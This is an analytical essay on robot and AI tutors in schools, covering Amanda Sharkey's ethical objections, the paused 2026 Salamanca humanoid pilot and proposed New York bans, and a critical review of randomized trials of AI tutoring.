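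### Sharkey's case against robot teachers

The robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey published the best-known argument against robot teachers in 2016. She argues that designers make a robot seem social by having it meet a child's eyes, match the child's expression and respond at the right moment, so it appears to understand and care when it does neither. She calls this deception, though she accepts that designers usually mean no harm and that people willingly go along with it.

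Sharkey warns that adults who overestimate the robot might put it in charge of a class, where it would have to judge behaviour it doesn't understand. She also warns that children might grow attached to a robot companion and prefer it to other children, who are less predictable and don't do as they're told. They might learn that being cruel to a friend has no consequences. A child who found out that the robot would befriend the next pupil just as readily might trust people less. Sharkey compares being fond of a robot to having a relationship with a psychopath, since the other side feels nothing in return.

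Sharkey also sees a dilemma in replacing teachers with robots. Young children learn better when they have a secure bond with their teacher. Children who don't bond with the robot lose that security, and those who do may model their values and manners on a machine. Either way, they have less contact with an adult who cares about them. She concludes that there are good reasons not to welcome full robot teachers, and that robot companions deserve "a cautious welcome at best". She allows that robots might be acceptable if they offer something children couldn't otherwise have.

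She also answers the objection that a robot is no worse than a teddy bear. A bear does nothing, so the child knowingly makes up its personality, while a robot moves and replies as if it had one of its own. A family dog, unlike a robot, knows the child and reacts to how the child treats it.

### Children who know it is a robot

Children might enjoy a robot tutor without being fooled by it, as they enjoy puppets. A student quoted by de Winter and colleagues said she was comfortable practising English with a robot because it was "just a toy" and she could say whatever she wanted. Her comfort depended on knowing that it wouldn't judge her, and the California students similarly felt freer to make mistakes with the "AI" tutor.

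LeTendre and Gray's pupils seem to have seen Pepper as both a machine and something like a person. They called it "it" when discussing its programming and often "she" when describing what happened in class. A group of girls would stand around it while one stroked its head to set off a routine such as "I'm ticklish today". They were delighted, even though they knew which action produced which line. By Koons's account, the ten weeks ended in disappointment, which does not suggest misplaced attachment.

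The reply is weaker for younger children. LeTendre mentions a five-year-old who kept sending letters to a robot for months after a handwriting study ended. Among the children who judged Nao and Alexa, the younger ones were also more likely to think the machines had minds. Even at the summer camp, one child who had found Pepper slightly scary asked the interviewer to "Just tell the robot I'm not trying to hurt its feelings." The child was probably eight or older and had just spent a session with a robot that others called programmed. The child may have been polite or may have believed that Pepper could be hurt.

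What adults tell children also matters. In the experiments in *The Minds That Matter*, the kind of mind a robot had affected whether children saw it as kind or intelligent, and whether they wanted to befriend it and learn from it. The L2TOR researchers introduced their Nao as "Robin", a peer who would be learning English along with the children. This was a mild fiction, since Robin wasn't learning English, and the researchers could have left it out. A school could tell children plainly that a robot has no feelings and still use it. That would meet part of Sharkey's objection, though the robot's behaviour would still suggest that it has feelings.

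Her worry about imitation has a little support. Newton and Newton describe a study in which children with diabetes, aged 8 to 12, learned about their condition from a robot. The children encouraged and complimented the robot, copied the way it spoke and picked up its vocabulary. This was harmless, and arguably useful if the words were medical. No study here followed children long enough to show whether they began treating other people differently.

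Pepper's failures are also not a good reason to worry less about newer robots. The pupils saw through it largely because it could answer a question worded one way but not another, and a robot with a language model gives them fewer such clues. If a more fluent robot kept children's interest for a year, they would be more likely to form the attachment Sharkey describes than they were with Pepper, which they tired of in ten weeks.

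Her claim about the loss of human contact is the hardest to test with these studies, because none of them reduced that contact much. Each child in the Dutch trial spent about two hours in total with the robot, with a researcher sitting a few feet behind, and then went back to class.

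## A humanoid teaching assistant bought and paused in New York State, 2026

In June 2026 the school board of Salamanca, a small city in western New York, agreed to buy a humanoid robot for its high school. Students would have met it in ordinary classes that autumn. The district suspended the plan on 24 July, while the manufacturer was still building the robot, so there are no results from students. The case is useful mainly as a record of what a school expected from a humanoid and why other adults objected.

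### Sally and Optio

Salamanca is the only incorporated city in the United States entirely within a Native American reservation, which belongs to the Seneca Nation. *Rural NY School District Will Be One of First to Bring Humanoid* (Manno, 2026) reports that about 32 percent of the district's roughly 1,300 students identify as American Indian or Alaska Native, and 79 percent are economically disadvantaged. The superintendent, Mark Beehler, said in an Associated Press story carried by Education Week (2026) that most students have to travel one or two hours to see new technology.

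The seller, Realbotix, had not worked in schools before. The deal began when a former colleague of Beehler's met an investor at a dinner and they discussed bringing the company's robots into education. The district agreed to pay $57,590 for a robot and a tutoring program. Realbotix lists that model at $95,000 and up, and its chief executive, Andrew Kiguel, called the district's price a discount.

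The robot, "Sally", was going to have silicone skin and long brown hair. It would sit in the classroom and move its face, arms and hands, but its legs wouldn't work. Students had helped choose its appearance, according to *Aborted plan for life-like robot in NY classroom alarms state teachers union* (Gould, 2026). The program, Optio, would appear on students' laptops as an avatar of the robot and help with homework at any hour, in more than 100 languages. If a student gave Sally an identification number in class, the robot would continue that student's conversation with the avatar. LearnLM had no memory of earlier conversations in the Eedi trial.

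The pilot would start in AI and robotics courses that use a curriculum from Woz ED, founded by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Realbotix planned to extend Optio to about 500 high school students in the autumn term, while Manno reports that the district would expand to other classes if the pilot succeeded. These plans are hard to reconcile because the company announced the pilot on 24 June, according to MeriTalk SLG, which would have left almost no time to evaluate it before an autumn expansion.

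Realbotix also advertised the pilot as the first humanoid robot and AI teacher's assistant in an American school district. That may be true of the combination, but a San Diego charter school had introduced two AI-powered robots the year before, and Saratoga Today's *Humanoid Robot Finds Home at Wood Road Elementary* describes two small Nao robots at a public school elsewhere in New York.

### Assistant or replacement

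Beehler and Realbotix consistently said that the robot would not replace anyone, and Beehler added that no robot could replace a human in a school. The headlines suggested otherwise. Fortune ran the same Associated Press story as Marcelo (2026) under the headline *An Upstate New York school district bought a $60K robot teacher*, and TechSpot's *New York school deploys AI teaching robot* (2026) described the school as already using a robot that Realbotix hadn't finished. A month later, Norden (2026) asked in *What an abandoned plan for a robot TA means for AI* whether robots would eventually replace human teachers, which Salamanca had never proposed.

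Even as an assistant, the robot would do some of a teacher's work. In Beehler's own example, a student asks Sally what an Arduino board (a small programmable circuit board) is, and Sally explains it, which is one of the main things a teacher does. The state education commissioner, Betty Rosa, noticed the same problem. The district had assured her that the robot would not deliver instruction, but she pointed out in a letter that a recent presentation to its school board had called it a "tutoring platform".

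Kiguel also suggested that teachers who lost their place in a lesson could ask Sally what came next. The robot would then be assisting a teacher who was still in charge of the class. Optio, helping with homework at eleven at night, would be doing a tutor's job by itself. At Eedi, a teacher approved every message before a pupil saw it, but nobody would have been at school at that hour to check Optio's messages. Salamanca was therefore proposing to replace some of a tutor's tasks, and there was no sign that it meant to cut a teacher's post.

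### Who accepted the robot, and who didn't

No high school student would have mistaken Sally, a seated robot whose purchase was on the school board's public agenda, for a member of staff, although Kiguel has said that Realbotix aims to make robots and AI that are "indistinguishable from humans". When people can tell that a humanoid in the room is a machine, the question is whether they will let it do the work.

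In Salamanca, the adults decided before the students had met the robot. Pandey reports in *Teachers Reject Humanoid Robot Classroom Trial* that Lacey Pihlblad, a high school teacher who leads the local teachers' union, called it "a massive step in the wrong direction" and thought most of her colleagues agreed. She wanted the district to pause both the robot and the software until more people had a say. Some Native American residents called the pilot's implementation "culturally tone deaf", and local residents questioned the choice of a school with many Native American students. Sierra Abrams, a parent, told Manno that adding AI contradicted the community's beliefs when the community already had environmental problems. Joplin Ficek, a recent graduate who works at a daycare, thought the district should hire more people instead.

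Many of the complaints were about Realbotix, which in 2024 had bought the company behind RealDoll, a maker of realistic sex dolls. Realbotix replied that the doll business had separate staff and technology, and that it was arranging to separate the ownership too. Other complaints were about privacy. The district said that Sally would not collect personal information or record audio or video, but a robot that resumes yesterday's conversation needs a stored record of it. Realbotix later made a narrower promise, that any information linked to a student would stay encrypted and under the district's control.

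A different seller and a better contract could have resolved those objections. But NYSUT (2026), the state teachers' union, raised an objection that would apply to any robot. Its president, Melinda Person, said that students need "real relationships with caring adults" who notice when they are struggling. The California tutoring study gives this some support, but some of its students felt freer to make mistakes with the "AI", and a shy teenager in Salamanca might have felt the same about Sally. The reports by Manno, Gould and the Associated Press quote no current student, so we don't know whether students shared the adults' objections.

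The program also had supporters, including the local state senator, George Borrello, who thought it could provide tutoring to students whose families can't afford it. Opponents weren't necessarily against technology. In the Alliance for Quality Education's *AQE Responds to Plans for Humanoid Robot at Salamanca High School* (2026), Zakiyah Shaakir-Ansari said that families want their children to learn to build and create with it.

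Rosa wrote to Beehler on 24 July that her department "remains concerned" about the effect of a humanoid in a high school classroom. *Western New York School District Hits Pause on Robot Teacher Amid Scrutiny* (Manno, 2026) reported that the district announced the pause hours later. The district said it was working on privacy agreements with the state and consulting the community, and gave no date for resuming. It described the plan as "on hold", though several headlines called it "aborted" or "abandoned".

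The objections all came within a few weeks, so we can't tell from the pause which one was decisive. A robot from a company with no connection to sex dolls might have reached the classroom, as the two in San Diego did, and the students' reactions would then have mattered more.

### What the pilot would have measured

Realbotix planned to measure student engagement, mastery of concepts and teachers' workload. It would have been judging its own product in Salamanca, which it called its "flagship deployment," and it hoped to sell the same arrangement to other districts. In its announcement, the company named no test, comparison group or procedure for asking parents' consent. Beehler told Manno that he would judge the program mainly by qualitative feedback from students and teachers.

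Such feedback would probably have been good at first, whatever the robot did. Pepper's pupils were also excited until the novelty wore off. Beehler also couldn't have judged from happy students in October whether anyone understood circuits better.

The plan to reach 500 students would have made a proper comparison harder. A district with 1,300 students in 13 grades has about 400 in the top four, so 500 was probably the whole high school. If everyone got Optio in the first term, there would be no similar students without it to compare them with. The district could instead have given it to a random half in the autumn and the other half in spring. With about 250 students in each group, the margin of error on a difference in test scores would have been roughly ±0.18 SD. The trial could detect a large benefit or harm, but it could easily miss an effect as small as the 0.17 SD that Eedi's whole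 platform produced in a year.

Such a trial would also have tested only Optio. To find out what Sally added, the school would have needed some classes with the avatar alone and others with both the avatar and the robot. The Dutch language trial made almost exactly this comparison and detected no benefit from the robot, so buying Optio without Sally would have been less risky, although the trial's pupils were five years old and its robot couldn't converse.

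It isn't clear that any of this research influenced the purchase. Realbotix cited no independent trial of either product in its announcement. Beehler's stated reasons were that the robots already came with the Woz ED material, that students would use AI whatever the school did, and that the company was willing to adapt its products.

Beehler also claimed that the software "removes the risk" of inappropriate, inaccurate or biased information, because it uses only approved material and replies "I don't know" when it lacks an answer. This claim is too strong, since the ChatGPT version of Jill Watson also answers only from course materials, and human markers still failed almost a quarter of its answers in one test. Sally might have done better with a newer model, but someone would have had to test that.

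The safeguards against harm had a similar gap. Kiguel said that references to suicide, self-harm and other flagged terms would alert school administrators, which would help with the worry that children confide in machines without an adult knowing. In a demonstration, he told the avatar that he was being bullied and wanted revenge, and it sympathised and advised him to tell a trusted adult. Unless a conversation like that also triggered an alert, it would still be up to the student to tell someone.

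### Two bills that would reserve teaching to people

New York had no rule for such a case. Person said in the Post-Journal's *Salamanca pauses use of educational robot* (2026) that a news story, alarmed parents and a commissioner's letter had stopped the robot, "not any law or policy of this state". The union NYSUT asked in its *Letter to Commissioner Betty A. Rosa* (2026) what problems a robot could solve better than a caring adult, and called for enforceable statewide limits. Legislators introduced two different proposals within a week of the pause.

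New York State Senator Shelley Mayer's *S10671* (2026) and its Assembly companion, *Assembly Bill A11693* (2026), would require every school district to adopt a policy against AI-enabled humanoids in instructional roles. Assemblywoman Yudelka Tapia's much broader bill, *A. 11662* (2026), would also forbid schools to use any chatbot, avatar or similar system as the primary instructor, and would require a certified educator or another authorised employee to direct every class.

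| What Salamanca planned | Under Mayer's bill | Under Tapia's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sally explains a circuit board to a student | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Students learn how Sally works and how to maintain it | Allowed | Allowed, if temporary |
| Optio helps in class under a teacher's supervision | Allowed | Allowed as a supplement |
| Optio helps with homework at night | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
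| Optio resumes yesterday's conversation | Allowed | Forbidden |

Mayer's bill has "artificial intelligence avatars" in its title, but it prohibits only physical robots. A school could therefore drop Sally and keep Optio, the part of the plan that would have reached 500 students. The bill's definition also requires the robot to use AI or machine learning to generate responses, so it might not cover an older Nao with prepared replies, like the one at Wood Road Elementary that claps and says "good job". Tapia's definition has no such condition, so under her bill the Nao would have to stop responding to children's answers.

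According to *Bans on robot teachers introduced* (Whittaker, 2026), Mayer's stated reason is her worry that children may struggle to tell authentic relationships from artificial ones. This worry applies more to young children than to Sally's students in Salamanca, who would have been teenagers. The research on Alexa and Nao found that children's belief that machines have minds weakens with age. Sally's students would be unlikely to think that the robot was fond of them, though they could still get attached to it.

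Tapia's bill would let schools use AI only under a certified educator's "direct supervision", a phrase it doesn't define. Eedi's 2025 arrangement, in which a teacher read each draft, would surely qualify, but its newer trial, in which a tutor joins when the pupil asks, might not. The bill would also forbid anyone to keep students' conversations after a session ends. That would protect privacy but make it hard to check later what the machine had taught. Google and Eedi found the five errors in LearnLM's drafts by going back over stored messages, which a New York school couldn't do under the bill.

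Neither bill has become law. Both belong to the 2025–2026 legislative session, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in 2027 if the legislature doesn't pass them by the end of December.

### A plan for 23,000 schools

Salamanca had teachers for the classes where it wanted to put Sally. The argument for robots looks different where schools have too few teachers or too little equipment. A South African plan would put AI robot tutors in 23,000 schools. Oscar Koopman, acting dean of education at Stellenbosch University, opposes treating such machines as teachers. In *Not everyone who teaches is a teacher* (2026), he asks whether the technology would survive conditions in South African classrooms and whether it would narrow the gap between rich and poor.

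Noise disrupted Pepper's hearing even in an unusually well-equipped American school. A tutor that answers by voice would have the same problem in any crowded room, and the problem would be worse in a school with nobody to repair the tutor.

The effect on inequality depends partly on cost. At Salamanca's discounted price, one robot with its software for each of South Africa's 23,000 schools would cost about $1.3 billion. At the $15,000 that Wood Road Elementary paid for each Nao, the total would be about $345 million. A bulk order would presumably be cheaper, but one robot can't tutor a whole school, and maintenance would add to the cost. South Africa would also have to show that the robots help its pupils in ways that cheaper devices, such as tablets, can't.

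## Software in place of the lesson: results with and without an adult in the room

Salamanca's students never got to use Optio, but other schools and universities have openly given students AI tutors, so detection isn't an issue there. The relevant questions are whether students use the tutor when it takes over part of a lesson and how much they learn.

### Young readers alone with a program

In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), Robinson, Gormley and colleagues at Stanford University tested how young children use an AI reading tutor when nobody sits with them. They ran randomized trials in two American school districts, and more than 80 percent of the children in the trials were economically disadvantaged. The program gave each child stories to read, along with instruction and feedback. Children were supposed to use it for at least two half-hour sessions a week, for 14 to 31 weeks.

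The researchers randomly assigned some children to work with the program alone and others to work in groups of two to five with a human tutor. The tutor encouraged the children and fixed technical problems but didn't teach reading. A session consisted of a ten-minute check-in, 15 minutes on the program and a few minutes of reflection. In District A, the tutors were staff at after-school programs for grades one to five. In District B, they were middle-school pupils who did well in English and had a free period, so a seven-year-old might have had a 12-year-old tutor.

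| | District A (after school, staff as tutors) | District B (in school, older pupils as tutors) |
|---|---|---|
| Children working alone | 90 | 145 |
| Children with a tutor | 84 | 36 |
| Never used the program, working alone | 39% | 47% |
| Average use, working alone | 2.2 minutes a week | 5.2 minutes a week |
| Extra use with a tutor | 1.0 minute a week | 4.4 minutes a week |
| Stories read, working alone | 0.28 a week | 1.14 a week |
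| Extra stories with a tutor | 0.20 a week (71% more) | 0.92 a week (80% more) |
| Difference in reading scores with a tutor | −0.05 SD | −0.13 SD |

The tutors' effect was small in absolute terms. In District A, the 71 percent increase in reading amounted to one extra story every five weeks, and the extra minute of use was not statistically significant at the .05 level. Tutors also didn't make children reliably more likely to try the program.

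Robinson and colleagues present this as a problem of engagement, but their figures suggest that many sessions may never have happened. Average use depends on how often children log in and how long they stay:

average minutes a week = share of weeks with any use × minutes in those weeks

In District B, children working alone used the program in about four weeks out of 22, averaging 26 minutes in each of those weeks. Over the full 22 weeks, that is a little under 5 minutes a week. The children worked for close to a full session when they logged in, so boredom halfway through doesn't explain the low average. Schools cancelling sessions, or adults forgetting to start them, would produce the same figures. In District A, children stayed for only 13 minutes in the weeks they used the program, so boredom may have played a larger part there.

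Usage also varied a lot between sites. At one after-school site, children with a tutor used the program for nearly 7 minutes a week, compared with 1 minute for those working alone. At another, children with a tutor used it for about half as long as those working alone. At one small school in District B, children used it for 18 minutes a week without tutors and 27 with them, close to the 30 minutes the provider recommends.

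Among the children working alone, those who used the program tended to be higher achievers already and were less likely to receive special education, so the children who most needed the practice were less likely to get it.

The reading scores are weak evidence of whether the program can teach, because both groups had it and the trials measured only the effect of adding a companion. Over the whole period, the companion added about 22 minutes of use in District A and 98 in District B. The margins of error on the reading scores were about 0.17 and 0.28 SD, far too wide to detect the effect of an hour or two of practice.

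A larger Indian experiment tested a similar idea and had a much better result. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, covers 83 government boarding schools that all had access to Khan Academy, a website for practising mathematics and other subjects. The researchers tested whether stronger support for running the sessions would increase use and learning, and, as the title indicates, the learning gains were large. If the Stanford children's main problem was that nobody reliably held the sessions, they needed this kind of help.

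### Teachers who planned lessons around Gemini

Teachers were heavily involved in a trial of Gemini in Sierra Leone. The LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI (2026), in *Teaching with Gemini*, enrolled 1,763 pupils from 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools. They randomly assigned half the classes in each school and grade to use Gemini in half their lessons for eight weeks. These classes used its Guided Learning mode, which mostly asks questions instead of giving solutions.

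The teacher set the goals of each lesson and wrote the opening prompts. Pupils then worked in pairs with Gemini on a shared tablet or computer. Afterwards, the teacher led a discussion and summed up. Teachers of the comparison classes had the same training but taught their usual lessons.

The classes with Gemini gained 0.26 SD more, with a 95 percent range of 0.03 to 0.49, so the benefit could be very small or larger than most education programs achieve. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of such trials, lists 1,423 pupils in the analysis, which means about a fifth of those enrolled are missing from it. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

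Unlike the Stanford children, most of these pupils used the software as much as planned. Classes averaged about 15 hours with Gemini, more than the 12 the researchers had asked for, while the children working alone in District A averaged less than an hour over the whole trial. About 97 percent of messages in the Gemini sessions were on topic. Teachers reported that pupils rushed to class for these sessions, although eight weeks is too short to rule out a novelty effect.

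Pupils with higher starting scores gained more, with the benefit rising by about 0.20 SD for each standard deviation of starting score. That implies a gain of roughly 0.45 SD for a pupil one standard deviation above average, and only 0.06 SD for a pupil one standard deviation below. The LearnLM Team suspects that low motivation, poor reading skills and unfamiliarity with computers held weaker pupils back.

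The team also says that teachers contributed as much as Gemini did. This is plausible, but the trial can't test it because every class had a teacher. It also can't separate Gemini's effect from that of the pair work and discussion that came with it. The result supports giving Gemini to teachers who plan their lessons around it, but provides little evidence about classes without a teacher.

### A tutor that most Tennessee pupils ignored

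In a Tennessee trial, an adult led every session, but pupils could choose whether to talk to the AI. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied daily remedial mathematics sessions for about 2,500 pupils in 18 middle schools over two years. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with its chatbot tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints and asks questions but does not give answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the schools also included practice software.

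Pupils with Khan Academy practised for about half an hour a week. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD more per year than those of the other pupils, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. The site's founder, Sal Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers to emphasise a figure of 0.14 SD. This is the second-year result adjusted for pupils who had left the remedial sessions:

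0.084 / 0.61 ≈ 0.14

Here 0.084 is the average gain across everyone in the chosen grades, and 0.61 is the share of the year they spent in the sessions. The adjustment is reasonable for a pupil who took part all year, but it adds no new evidence and assumes that pupils got no lasting benefit after leaving.

Nearly every pupil (96 percent) sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the typical pupil sent nothing on two-thirds of the days they practised, and used it in only 17 percent of exercises in which they had made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages from the second year:

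| What pupils sent Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of its questions | 39% |
| A click on a ready-made prompt | 24% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 15% |
| Minimal replies such as "idk", or requests for the answer | 13% |
| Something off-task, such as asking for a joke | 9% |

Pupils who mastered more skills tended to score higher, but chatting more did not predict higher scores once the researchers accounted for skills mastered. Pupils weren't randomly assigned to chat, so this is weak evidence about what the tutor could do, but it suggests that most of the gain came from practice.

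In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself but found no detectable increase in pupils' messages to the tutor, so the extra click probably wasn't what had put them off. Sal Khan told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor had been a "non-event" for most students. In the same article, Philip Oreopoulos said the tutor was ready for a keen student, but most students don't use it that way.

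*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), a companion experiment, tested AI help that was harder to ignore and found that it improved pupils' next attempt after a mistake. On a delayed test, the most encouraging result came from combining the AI with practice that required three correct answers in a row, but it was only marginally significant. Eedi's AI tutor similarly helped pupils with the next question but not with the later standardised test.

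Pupils might use a tutor more if it resembles someone they know. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a program available to 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona during the 2025–26 school year. Pupils could talk aloud to a cartoon avatar of their own teacher, and the real teacher chose the problems. Half the pupils solved at least two problems a week, a high share for this kind of software, though only 6 percent used it for half an hour a week. Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, who studied the program, thinks pupils wanted to use it because it was like talking to their own teacher.

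Nobody has compared Goblins with and without the avatar, so Goblins' appeal could also come from the choice of problems or from being able to speak Spanish to it. Pupils who solved two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in mathematics than similar pupils who used Goblins less, but they may have been more motivated.

### University students who turned to the tutor instead of the course

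Liu also led a trial at Maryland of the university's own AI assistant. The provost wanted a test before offering it to all 40,000 students, Barshay reports. For *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave it to 15 of 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students between them in autumn 2025. The assistant used GPT-4o. Instructors chose the materials it drew on and could set it to explain directly or to tutor.

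Among sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. Across all the courses, the drop was 0.29 SD, but this estimate was less certain (p < .10). Students with the assistant also took part much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments (0.90 SD). The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students.

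About 74 percent of students' requests sought information, explanations or solutions, while only 0.7 percent asked for feedback on their own work. Students who used the assistant were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. Some students seem to have used the assistant in place of part of their instructors' work, even though the instructors were still teaching.

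The size of the loss is uncertain because there were only 15 instructors on each side, and fewer in the within-course comparison. Instructors assign grades and decide how many quizzes and discussions to put online, so a few strict graders or a few courses with little online work could have greatly affected the result. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, calls the study important but questions the headline result.

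Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. Instructors in that trial attended training and workshops and designed the AI themselves, while those at Maryland chose materials and settings for a ready-made assistant. This could explain the difference in results, but the two trials also used different software.

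Using AI can also make a class less appealing to students even when a human teacher leads it. In *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, Barshay (2026) reports on a randomized trial in which students found AI-assisted classes less interesting, less enjoyable and less important.

### A Harvard physics course and a Turkish high school

In the best-known success for an AI tutor, no teacher was present during the lesson. Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller tested the tutor with 194 students in Kestin's physics course for life scientists, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). Each student learned one topic in class and another with the AI tutor, in random order, over two consecutive weeks. The comparison was demanding because the classes used active learning, in which students solve problems together with an instructor's help. On a test immediately afterwards, their scores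 had improved roughly twice as much with the AI tutor.

The course team had written instructions for the tutor to follow in each lesson, so teachers had done much of the work in advance. The students were also at Harvard, studying for their own course. Two lessons and an immediate test can't show whether they would have kept studying this way for a term, or remembered the physics at the end of it.

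The 17 percent drop in exam scores that Qadir and Mumtaz recount comes from an experiment in Turkey. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high-school pupils practising mathematics. One, much like ordinary ChatGPT, raised practice scores by 48 percent but led to the drop once the researchers took it away. The other used hints that teachers had prepared and didn't give away answers. It raised practice scores by 127 percent and avoided the drop, but pupils did no better on the exam than those without AI.

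The likely explanation is that pupils with the unrestricted version copied answers instead of working them out. Their practice scores improved because they reflected GPT-4's work as well as the pupils' own. This is a serious problem for any school that judges a tutor by how well pupils do while using it.

Guided use of AI raised test scores in one experiment but not reliably in another. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes an experiment by Hou and colleagues in which 95 undergraduates reviewed material on construction engineering. Students who used AI with structured prompts scored 0.86 SD higher on a later test than those with only lecture slides, while those who used AI freely scored about the same as the slides group (0.09 SD higher). In a trial by Franco and colleagues, neither unrestricted nor guided AI reliably changed exam scores, and students with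 AI attempted fewer practice questions.

### What separates the gains from the losses

| Trial | What people did | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, two districts | Tutors encouraged children but didn't teach | The same program without a tutor | No gain in reading |
| Sierra Leone | Teachers planned and led each lesson | Usual lessons | +0.26 SD |
| Tennessee | Adults supervised small groups | Usual remedial lessons | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
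| Maryland | Instructors taught as usual, and students used the AI if they wished | The same courses without the AI | −0.37 SD in grades |
| Harvard | Teachers prepared the AI's lessons but weren't present | Active-learning classes | About twice the gain |
| Turkey, unrestricted GPT-4 | Pupils practised in school | Practice without AI | 17% lower on the exam |

Harvard's students learned a lot without an adult in the room, while Tennessee's pupils gained little with one, so the presence of an adult doesn't by itself explain these results.

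Time on the software partly explains why the total gain was about four times as large in Sierra Leone as in Tennessee. In Sierra Leone, each hour with Gemini raised scores by about 0.016 SD. In Tennessee, each hour on Khan Academy raised them by about 0.007 SD, and treated pupils averaged about 6 hours in the first year and 11 in the second. The gain per hour was therefore only about twice as large in Sierra Leone. Both hourly figures have wide margins of error, so the true rates might be the same.

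By the same arithmetic, the Stanford tutors couldn't have raised reading scores detectably. Even at Sierra Leone's rate, 98 extra minutes would add about 0.03 SD. That rate comes from older pupils learning mathematics, so it is only a rough guide, but the true gain would have to be about ten times larger for District B's trial to detect it.

Time spent with the software helps only if it replaces something less useful. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, it replaced half the ordinary lessons, and in Tennessee it replaced other remedial work. In Turkey it probably replaced pupils' own attempts at the problems, which are the useful part of practice. At Maryland it may have replaced discussions, quizzes and questions to the instructor. A chatbot that is always available can easily displace these because asking it takes less effort.

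Motivation matters as well, especially when students are on their own. The Hechinger Report describes an after-school Python course in which nearly 800 Taiwanese high-school students used the same AI tutor. The researchers randomly gave half of them problems whose difficulty adjusted to their progress, and gave the rest a fixed sequence. The first group practised for about an hour per module, at least twice as long as the others, and did better on the final exam. But all these students had volunteered for a course that could help them get into university, and volunteers are the students most likely to keep working without an adult. *StudentBench* also relied on volunteers, recruited by inviting about 70,000 people.

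Adults can supply that motivation, but they are expensive. The Tennessee program cost about $15 per pupil a year because schools were already paying the adults in the room. Intensive human tutoring costs several thousand dollars, and Oreopoulos and Low estimate its yearly benefit at 0.2 to 0.4 SD. Ken Koedinger, who helped pioneer tutoring software, told The Hechinger Report that his team is having more success using AI to alert remote human tutors when a student loses focus. One tutor could then help more students, though people would still have to respond to the alerts.

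### Students who could ask a machine or a teaching assistant

*Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 309 cybersecurity students at an American public university through a 15-week course built around nearly 400 practical challenges. Students could get help from a person or from an AI tutor running on GPT-4o, which could see their latest file and recent commands and had instructions to guide them with questions. They sent the tutor 142,526 messages during the term.

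At the end, the researchers asked 293 of the students to compare the software with the course's human teaching assistants. Students who hadn't used an assistant for a particular purpose could skip that question.

| Purpose | Students who compared | Rated the AI worse than human assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing up confusion | 226 | 61% |
| Understanding concepts | 234 | 58% |
| Finding bugs | 224 | 50% |

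The AI did best on the most mechanical task. Clearing up confusion is harder because the student may not know what to ask. A person can often work out what the student needs from a vague question.

When students described the AI's advantages in their own words, they most often mentioned that it was always available (25 students). Eight mentioned lower social barriers, including one who didn't feel judged by it. Students in the California study said much the same about their "AI" tutor. These were voluntary comments rather than ratings, so they show what some students valued but not how many would prefer the AI at midnight to an assistant the next morning.

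Fifty-seven percent of the students stopped using the AI or used it less as the term went on. The most common reason, given by 77 of them, was that it did badly on the harder challenges. Others said it repeated itself or was wrong. Students who asked more focused questions trusted it less, which suggests that the low ratings weren't just the result of using it badly. The course ran in spring 2025, and a current model would probably handle the hard challenges much better. That might win back students who stopped using it, but it wouldn't necessarily help a student who can't yet say what is confusing.

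### Alpha School

Alpha School, a chain of private schools that began in Austin, Texas, comes closest to lessons without teachers. Pupils spend about two hours each morning learning academic subjects from software that adjusts to their progress. The software is mostly practice apps rather than chatbots. Afternoons are for workshops on skills such as public speaking and running a business.

Alpha calls its adults "guides". They don't give academic lessons, but they set goals with pupils, encourage them and run the workshops. Pupils can also earn rewards for finishing their work. The Stanford tutors did something similar, but Alpha's guides have far more time, are better organised and do it as their whole job. Alpha has offered guides six-figure salaries, more than most American teachers earn, so it has changed what the adults do without saving money on them.

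The school publishes results from MAP, a standardised test used by many American schools and the source of the Tennessee scores. Alpha says its classes score in the top one or two percent nationally and that its pupils learn at least twice as fast as others. If the software and guides caused these results, their effect would be far more impressive than that in any trial in the table above.

The high scores by themselves show little, because tuition in Austin was $40,000 a year in 2025, and children whose parents can pay that would usually score well anywhere. It would be fairer to compare Alpha's students with those at other expensive private schools, or better still with children who applied to Alpha and didn't get in.

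The growth figures are better evidence because they compare pupils with others who started from similar scores. But pupils with similar scores can still differ in their parents, help at home and willingness to work alone at a screen. Families choose Alpha knowing how it teaches, so its pupils are probably more likely than average to suit that method. Even in the Stanford trials, where most children came from poor families, those who used the software without a tutor were already the stronger pupils.

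Pupils who leave can also raise the average. Suppose a school has 100 pupils who grow at exactly the national rate of 1.0, and the 20 slowest, who average 0.2, move elsewhere. The remaining 80 now average

(100 × 1.0 − 20 × 0.2) / 80 = 1.2

The school would appear to teach 20 percent faster than average without changing anything. Departures on this scale couldn't produce a doubling by themselves, but they could add to the effects of family background and rewards that make pupils try harder on the test.

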